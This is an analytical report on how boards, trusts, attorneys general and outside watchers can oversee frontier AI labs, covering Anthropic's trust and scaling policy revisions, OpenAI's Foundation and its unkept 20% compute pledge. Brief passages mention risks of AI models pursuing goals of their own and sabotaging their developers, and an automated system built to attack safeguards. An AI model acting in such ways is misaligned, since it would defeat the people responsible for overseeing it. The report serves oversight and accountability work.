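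Part-time directors also need technical help. Even a capable scientist cannot check thousands of test transcripts in the few days a quarter that directors spend on board work. The committee could hire two or three engineers who own no shares in the lab to rerun a sample of tests and read the logs. Such staff would also help Anthropic's trustees, since they are further from the company than its directors.

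Finally, the board needs deadlines for hearing about safety problems. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Directors should hear sooner. A reasonable rule would require the lab to tell the committee's chair within 24 hours about any serious incident, or any test result that crosses a threshold in its safety framework, the lab's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A written account would follow within three days. Under that rule, Moreau's directors would have had eight days before the launch to read the result and call a meeting.

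### A sample quarterly pack

The regular papers for a lab's board might contain the items below. Managers could game every one of them, even if they believe they are sparing the board unnecessary detail.

| Item | How managers could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| For each launch, the testing time that safety staff requested and the time they got | Staff learn to request only what they expect to get | Directors privately ask testers how long they would take if there were no launch date |
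| Full results for each dangerous capability, with the number of attempts and hours of expert effort | Testers try less hard, or test an earlier version of the model | The board's engineers repeat a sample of tests on the released version |
| Tests that the lab shortened, postponed or never ran | Managers drop a test from the plan before the quarter starts | Compare with the plan that the board received last quarter |
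| Every incident, with the dates of discovery and of the report to directors | Managers relabel serious incidents as routine bugs | A director picks ten entries at random and reads the original records |
| Exceptions and changes to the safety framework | Managers rewrite a rule so that they need no exception | A marked-up copy of the text, with the name of whoever proposed each change |
| Models in use only inside the lab, and how much of their activity the lab monitors | The figure leaves out training runs or experimental systems | Reconcile it with the lab's records of computing use |
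| Safety complaints and departures of safety staff | Managers settle complaints informally, before anyone logs them | The board's own lawyer conducts the exit interviews |
| Outside evaluators' findings, including passages that the company removed | Managers choose a friendly evaluator or a narrow question | The committee chooses the evaluator and receives the report directly |

The definitions should stay the same from quarter to quarter so that directors can see trends. A manager can hide a bad figure in a 400-page report, so the board might limit reports to 25 pages and keep the original files open for inspection.

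Random checks are valuable even when directors have little time. Suppose a lab makes 12 launch decisions in a quarter, and managers have removed a warning from two of the files. A director who picks three files at random has a 45% chance of opening at least one of the two. Over four such quarters, the chance rises to 91%. The director still has to notice that something is missing, which is another reason to have engineers who know what a complete file looks like.

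### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand, describes a "novel" structure in which two small groups control the election of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

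In practice the board has seven seats. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four directors, one of them subject to an additional approval, and the general vote elects three. The founders' share is enough to decide the general vote by itself, so they control three seats rather than the whole board. Their power and the trust's can't be added together, because the two groups elect directors separately.

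The founders vote as a bloc. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast their share of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot agree, their votes follow those of the public stockholders, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders lose their share once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

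The trustees can choose directors, but the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Their formal rights to information also look limited. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. That would help if the board planned to sell the company, but a decision to launch a model on schedule might not require notice. Because the trustees are not directors, section 220(d) does not cover them. The trust is a stockholder, but the 2025 amendments narrowed what stockholders can demand. A separate agreement may give trustees more access, but the trust agreement is not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous analyst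 loops.

Outsiders also struggle to establish exactly who can override the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The pre-listing charter contained no such mechanism, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

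### How strong is the trust?

On paper, the trust is a serious check. Four of the seven directors can dismiss a chief executive, and neither the founders nor outside investors can replace those four through an ordinary election. The trustees do not profit from an early model launch. The large suppliers that invested in Anthropic, including Amazon and Google, hold shares with no general vote, so they cannot punish the trust for a costly delay by voting against it.

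Critics made the opposite case well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might mean little if stockholders could overrule it. Involving employees may not reassure such critics much. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff revolted in his favor. Employees who own shares and admire their chief executive might well side with the founders in the very kind of dispute the trust exists for. At Anthropic, they might instead side with the trustees over a safety problem, but nobody has tested this.

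The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was vacant, so its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats, and according to loops the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

The trustees are also not fully independent. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but Zinner reported that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects members of such a committee to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company."

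One trustee has already taken a management job at Anthropic. When the company announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment to the trust, it said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but other trustees now know that such a job is possible. A ban on working for Anthropic for two years after leaving the trust would remove the temptation.

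Trustees and directors may also lack technical expertise. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less if they choose directors who understand the technology. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may ask excellent questions, but they would need technical staff to check the answers.

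The trust is probably strong enough to replace a leader it distrusts, but the trustees have no publicly known right to the records that would help them judge whether a leader is trustworthy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had also seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust could fix much of this by electing only directors who promise to adopt an information pack and share it with the trustees.

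### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's terms.

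These conditions give OpenAI an explicit power to stop a release, which Anthropic's trust does not have. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough, after advice from an internal group. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes or halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reported. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, can also attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive.

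Other conditions concern the directors' motives and independence. The most important, according to the campaign group Not for Private Gain (2026), is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally weigh stockholders' profits against its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet this condition. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

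The attorneys general also get information directly. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the Foundation's board must check in with them twice a year, and senior members of the company must do so every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights, and the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. They are the only overseers in either structure whom nobody at the company can appoint, pay or outvote, but they know less about AI than the people who report to them.

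Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control illusory, saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes a little too far, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, although he was back within days. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason for doubt. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that people who sit on both find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

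If a committee never halts a release, it may be timid, or every release may have been safe enough. The Foundation could make the committee's record easier to judge by publishing how many launches the committee examined, how often it asked for changes and how often managers made them.

### Labs with a controlling owner

At the other large American labs, one person or a parent company has the last word:

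- **Google DeepMind** is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company in which Google's two founders hold just over half of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.
- **Meta** has a single controlling stockholder, Mark Zuckerberg, who is also its chairman and chief executive. With about 60% of the votes, he can replace any director.
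- **xAI** has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Fan and Nguyen, two legal scholars, traced its original structure to concerns about AI safety. It began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024, with no public announcement.

Directors at these companies can still inspect records and still have a duty to monitor, but they have no realistic way to overrule the person in control. A separate safety committee would be especially useful at these companies because the rest of their business is so large that AI safety may get only a few minutes at a board meeting.

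Lévesque (2026) compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and argued that despite their different structures, all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. This is a useful warning against judging a lab by its charter, but it is less conclusive about the newest arrangements, because OpenAI's conditions date only from October 2025 and the Anthropic founders' share from November 2026. Neither has yet faced a public dispute in which safety would clearly cost billions of dollars.

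### Seeing, acting and keeping the job

An overseer needs to find out about a problem, have the power to respond, and stay in the job long enough to do both. The structures above differ widely in which of these they provide.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can do | Who can end their term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directors elected by the trust | Company records, under section 220(d) | Outvote the other three directors and replace the chief executive | The trust |
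| Anthropic's trustees | Notice of certain board actions, and whatever the company shares | Elect and remove four directors | Fellow trustees, who can decline to renew a one-year term |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety information that reaches the company's board | Halt a release | The rest of the Foundation's board |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Regular check-ins and advance notice of some changes | Go to court | Voters |
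| Meta's directors | Company records, under section 220(d) | Replace the chief executive, if he does not replace them first | Zuckerberg |

The possibility of removal can influence directors even if no one is removed. A Meta director who wants to see an embarrassing test result knows that Zuckerberg can replace them with someone less curious, and may decide not to ask. No refusal or dismissal is then recorded, so the absence of conflict is poor evidence that directors are satisfied. The number of documents they requested outside the regular board pack over the past two years would be more informative, and if they requested none, someone should ask them why.

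Automatic reporting helps because nobody has to risk their seat by asking for information. Fixed terms also help, as does a rule requiring a written reason for removing a safety committee member. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, American securities law already requires the company to disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director has written about it. This rule has protected Anthropic's directors since the listing, but it does not cover the trustees, so one of them could leave over an unsafe launch without the public ever learning why.

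## Checking promises and public statements against the record

People with no right to see a lab's records can still compare its promises with its conduct. Labs publish their safety policies, and some also publish every old version. Someone has to copy each promise on the day the lab makes it, because the wording may change before the promise matters.

### A register of commitments

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the conduct of AI companies, has compiled a public list of their commitments. It argued that labs should distinguish binding commitments from plans. If a safety measure is worthwhile only when every lab adopts it, a lab should promise to adopt it once the others do, and explain what assurance it would need from them.

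A useful register records each promise's exact words, date, measure, deadline, judge, exceptions and outcome. The exact words matter because paraphrases tend to make promises sound firmer or weaker than they were. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted an early statement that Anthropic's safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its safeguards fell behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted another early passage that said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." The measure must also be precise, so a pledge like OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power has to specify what the 20% is a share of.

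Many promises leave most of these fields blank. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says what the company will do if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. The table compares that promise with a version an outsider could check.

| Field | Anthropic's promise | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "We will make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" | Anthropic will match the competitor's results or publish its reasons for not doing so |
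| Date | February 24, 2026 | The same |
| Measure | None | The share of attacks stopped when one outside tester tries the same attacks on both companies' models |
| Deadline | None | 180 days after the competitor publishes its results |
| Who decides | Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Exceptions | Anthropic need not delay any model | One extension of 90 days, with a published reason |
| Outcome | Open to argument | Met, missed or extended |

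Precise promises have drawbacks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, warned in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that staff may follow the letter of a rigid rule while ignoring its purpose, and that a rule can turn out to be bad for safety when circumstances change. The testable version reduces these risks by fixing the result, the date and the judge while letting Anthropic choose the method.

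Anthropic already keeps something close to a register. Since February 2026 it has published a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and it logs what happens to each one. Three of the goals had the following outcomes by October 19, 2026.

| Goal | First target | Outcome, as Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of two ambitious security projects | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved," with little work on physical security |
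| An automated system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Completed early. It matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Measures to keep Claude's behavior in line with its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired. Anthropic did much of the work, but tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended |

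Few companies publish their delays, so the log deserves some credit, but Anthropic chose the goals, measured its own progress and announced the results. The third goal needs following up because Anthropic retired it 18 days after its October 1 deadline. The company said it was still thinking about which alignment goals work best. Until it sets a new one, the roadmap has no dated goal specifically for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. The next deadline outsiders can check is December 15, 2026, when Anthropic is due to publish a proposal on evaluators who work inside labs.

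### Four ways to stop keeping a promise

Suppose Moreau's lab promised in January to test every new model for 30 days before launch. Launching a model after 21 days of testing would be a breach. Changing "30" to "21" on the website without telling anyone would be a silent edit. Announcing the change in March, with reasons, when no model is close to launch, would be an open revision made before the promise affects any launch. The lab might instead make the same announcement nine days before a launch, just as the promise starts to constrain the lab.

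Early and late revisions of a promise could be announced in identical words, so the register also needs to record which models were nearing completion and what the lab's own tests had found. A late revision isn't proof of bad faith, because labs often discover that a rule is badly designed only when they have to obey it. But a strategic leader has a good reason to wait, since the promise brings goodwill until it is revised. Revising early gives up some of that goodwill, so it is mild evidence of honesty, even if it reveals that the leader was never willing to make the sacrifice.

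Breaches vary in importance too. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Weak tests are more dangerous than a missed deadline because they can make a risky model look safe, though the missed deadline is easier to put in a headline.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

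Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The table lists the main revisions that loosened the policy. It draws on the policy's changelog and on the history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason | What was happening |
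|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three. It could also lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and no longer only in an "extreme emergency" | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | It had just missed a testing deadline |
| March 2025 | It no longer had to define the tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Its first ASL-3 model was two months away |
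| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Such thefts added little to the risks that ASL-3 covered | It activated ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause and turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | Pausing alone would let less careful labs set the pace | It was struggling to rule out one of its thresholds |
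| July 8, 2026 | It narrowed the threshold for AI that automates research. At least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff, would see complete risk reports | The old wording did not express what it meant, and some details were too sensitive | Its next risk report came out in August |

Other changes tightened the policy. The 2026 rewrite added public risk reports every three to six months, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks its competitors create, the board and the trust must now approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

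The March 2025 change led to an argument over what counts as a silent edit. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping a promise without public scrutiny. After publication, Obsolete added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, did discuss the change. The website's own summary of that version did not mention that the promise was gone. It is fair to call the change quiet, though not silent, because a busy reader would miss it but a determined one could find it.

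The timing of the May 2025 change makes it look worse. Some critics suspected that Anthropic could not meet its original security standard and had lowered it just in time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presented the launch under ASL-3 as a precaution, since the company had not established that the model needed those safeguards. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against sophisticated technical employees with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account makes the critics' suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it. A director could settle the matter by asking for the last security assessment from before May 14.

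### Dropping the pause

In explaining the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. It cited a study in which the research organization RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

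Karnofsky's account is more revealing because it describes how the old rules affected people inside the company. Under the policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company." He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments. He also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

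Karnofsky's critics mostly agreed that the old policy was unworkable, but complained that Anthropic had benefited from people's belief in it. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he had only said the policy drew clear lines, which did not mean the company would never move them. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. But he conceded in his own post that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

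Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, which openly dropped the promise, but came to prefer it to the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also suggested that Anthropic could have offered firmer commitments in exchange, such as a minimum number of staff for its new safety goals.

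The change to the pause promise was an open revision made before the promise took effect. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, but had not concluded that any already had. The rewrite also removed a lower threshold that was much closer to taking effect, for models that could do the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was finding this threshold increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Dropping that requirement probably spared Anthropic little work, because it had already begun to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its models.

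A board can conclude from this history that Anthropic's leaders are unwilling to promise a long pause unless their competitors pause too. It can infer much less about their motives, because a sincere leader and a strategic one could both argue that stopping would only help less careful rivals.

The policy still contains a promise that could become expensive. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, and the first has proved hard to define. The company changed its definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. According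 to Webull (2026), the August risk report found that no model had crossed it, but with less confidence than before. METR, an independent evaluator, had already judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. The register should therefore keep every version of the definition and apply the oldest as well as the newest.

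### What scorecards measure

Several groups have scored many labs at once. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% in the first version of the paper and 54% in the later one. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

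A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A lab that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get the same score as one that leaves them exposed. A company can also raise its score just by publishing more.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks aren't only a result of comparing a young industry with nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of thresholds. The study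 also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from honest revision when a company kept no changelog. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their policies and conduct. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. The panel relied mainly on public information and companies' answers to a survey.

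OpenAI leads one of these rankings and Anthropic another, because the first rewards public evidence of action and the second rewards detailed promises. Neither measures what a leader would give up. Hart and Moreau could publish identical frameworks and receive identical scores until the week of the pathogen test. Scorecards are better at finding missing promises, and a chief executive can hardly tell the board that a promise is impossible to make if a competitor has already made it.

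### A promise that 181 chief executives signed

A study of ordinary companies suggests also checking whether a public promise changed any of the company's own rules. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

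Legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to serve all stakeholders, who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said their board had not. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) then examined the governance documents of more than 100 listed companies that had signed. Many had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but the changes generally did not improve the position of employees or other groups, and most companies kept language that put shareholders first. When shareholders asked how the companies would carry out the statement, most replied that it required no changes.

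The companies could answer that they signed because they already treated these groups well. That may be true of some, but then employees and communities learned nothing from the statement about what would change. The same questions apply to a lab, namely whether its board voted on the promise and whether anyone's duties, budget or pay changed afterward. Anthropic does better than the Roundtable's signatories on board approval, because its board must approve every change to its policy.

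### What leaders tell investors and tax authorities

Leaders also describe their companies to people who can punish them for false statements. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false claim in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Directors can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. By contrast, American courts usually regard phrases like "safety comes first" as too vague for an investor to rely on. When an essay and a filing disagree about a fact, such as who can dismiss the chief executive, the filing is the better source.

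In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026, Amodei discussed in detail the possibility of AI systems turning against humanity and treated it as a serious danger. Anthropic's registration statement, by Mowshowitz's reading, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. According to Mowshowitz, it also presents the use of AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic's roadmap says this process could make AI progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. The company has promised that by January 15, 2027, it will publish a policy proposal on the pace of development or explain why it decided not to.

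The statements do not strictly contradict one another. A company can race while asking governments to slow everyone down, and both Amodei's essay and the filing reject the idea that Anthropic should stop alone. They differ in emphasis, which in a filing depends heavily on lawyers. Lawyers include a warning about almost anything that might go wrong, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it disclosed. They also prefer familiar wording to a chief executive's speculation about the end of civilization. The tone of a warning is therefore weak evidence of whether the leader is worried or complacent. Specific statements are better evidence, such as the size of a contract to buy computing power or a plan that the company tells investors it will not pursue alone.

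It is easy to read too much into a change in wording, such as the one in OpenAI's tax returns. American charities file a public return each year, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. In its 2023 return, OpenAI's nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its 2024 return, it dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence in public since 2018, so someone may simply have updated the return to match. The change still looks like an admission that priorities had shifted, particularly since OpenAI was then restructuring its business to raise money. A director could ask who proposed the new wording and why.

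Violating a safety framework is also starting to carry legal penalties. Stelling and colleagues noted that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. That would be a minor expense for Moreau, who faced a $300 million loss from a six-week delay. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, so readers should check which of its promises appear in that document and which only in the voluntary policy.

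### Lobbying and political money

Leaders who publicly ask for regulation can still oppose it in private. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the same bill. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, before it passed.

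OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. American disclosure forms list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so these filings don't show what the companies wanted.

Donations are clearer evidence of priorities, since political groups usually make their aims public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The money was their own, so it is better evidence of Brockman's priorities than of OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own political committees to back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

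Anthropic's donation fits what its leaders say in public, but it could also serve the company's interests. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what labs already do, and a lab that already publishes risk reports would gain if the law made its rivals pay to produce them too. Support for a rule is stronger evidence of sincerity when the rule would make the lab change its own plans.

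The most useful records are the amendments a company proposes to bills, because they show which obligations it wanted to remove. Some of its letters to legislators are public, and journalists can request others under public records laws. Directors can ask the head of policy for all the letters and compare their dates with those of the chief executive's speeches.

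## Measuring what a lab spends on safety

Few outsiders see how a lab divides its resources, so the division brings less goodwill than a speech or a donation and is better evidence of what leaders want. Labs fight most over computing power, or compute, which means time on the specialized chips that train models, run experiments and serve customers. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes that passage and builds an economic model on it, in which every chip used for safety research is unavailable to customers and to the researchers building stronger models.

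When chips are scarce, an executive who gives the safety team a thousand of them for a month has to turn down another team, so the decision is evidence of the executive's priorities. Lending the safety team chips that would otherwise sit idle is much weaker evidence, because the lab gives up almost nothing.

Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of how much capability research (making models more powerful) would slow if a lab moved compute from it to safety research. The model assumes a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. It also assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving capability research's share would leave it at about 71% of its original speed. Doubling the safety share to 10% by taking compute from capability research would slow that research by only about 5%.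 The slowdown at a real lab could be quite different, but the lab's own forecasters can estimate it.

Directors should also ask which work lost chips to safety. Taking chips from customers reduces revenue without delaying the next model, while taking them from capability research does delay it. A leader who will give up revenue but never accept a delay cares more about winning the race than about this year's income.

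### What to measure, and who has the records

Compute is the most telling measure at most labs, but it is not the only one.

| Measure | What to ask for | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | Chip-hours for safety research and for every other use, by quarter | The engineers who run the computing clusters |
| Place in the queue | How long safety jobs wait, and how often other jobs interrupt them | The same engineers, in the scheduling logs |
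| Requests refused | Each request for extra compute, the answer, and who gave it | The executives who allocate compute |
| Headcount and seniority | Safety staff as a share of technical staff, their rank, and transfers to product teams | Human resources |
| Budget | Pay, outside contracts and the cost of compute | The finance department |
| Launches delayed | Planned and actual dates, with the reason for each change | Product managers and the safety team |

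Refused requests for chips are especially useful because they show what safety staff wanted and could not get, but they need to be compared with the refusal rate for other teams. Suppose Moreau's lab turns down 16 of the safety team's 20 requests in a quarter. If it also turns down 80% of requests from other research teams, a shortage of chips explains the refusals, but if it turns down only 20% of them, safety is a low priority.

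### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) worded the company's compute pledge in two ways. The opening paragraph said OpenAI was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." A later passage spread the 20% over four years, assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment," and said many teams would contribute. The announcement also said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

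The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

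Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Altman and afterward stopped working at the company. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If the five are right, safety research at OpenAI depended on one person's influence. The other account is worse for the company, because it suggests that nobody had arranged to deliver what the announcement promised.

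According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. The two investigations support each other, though less strongly if they relied on some of the same people.

By then OpenAI had given a different account of the pledge. In a July 2024 letter that Senator Schatz's office published, several US senators asked whether OpenAI would still dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. OpenAI replied that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company." It said it still upheld the commitment but gave no current percentage. Altman made a similar statement on social media, which NDTV reproduced.

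| Version | Who gets the compute | For what | 20% of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, opening paragraph | The new team, on a natural reading | Controlling superintelligent AI | Compute "secured to date" |
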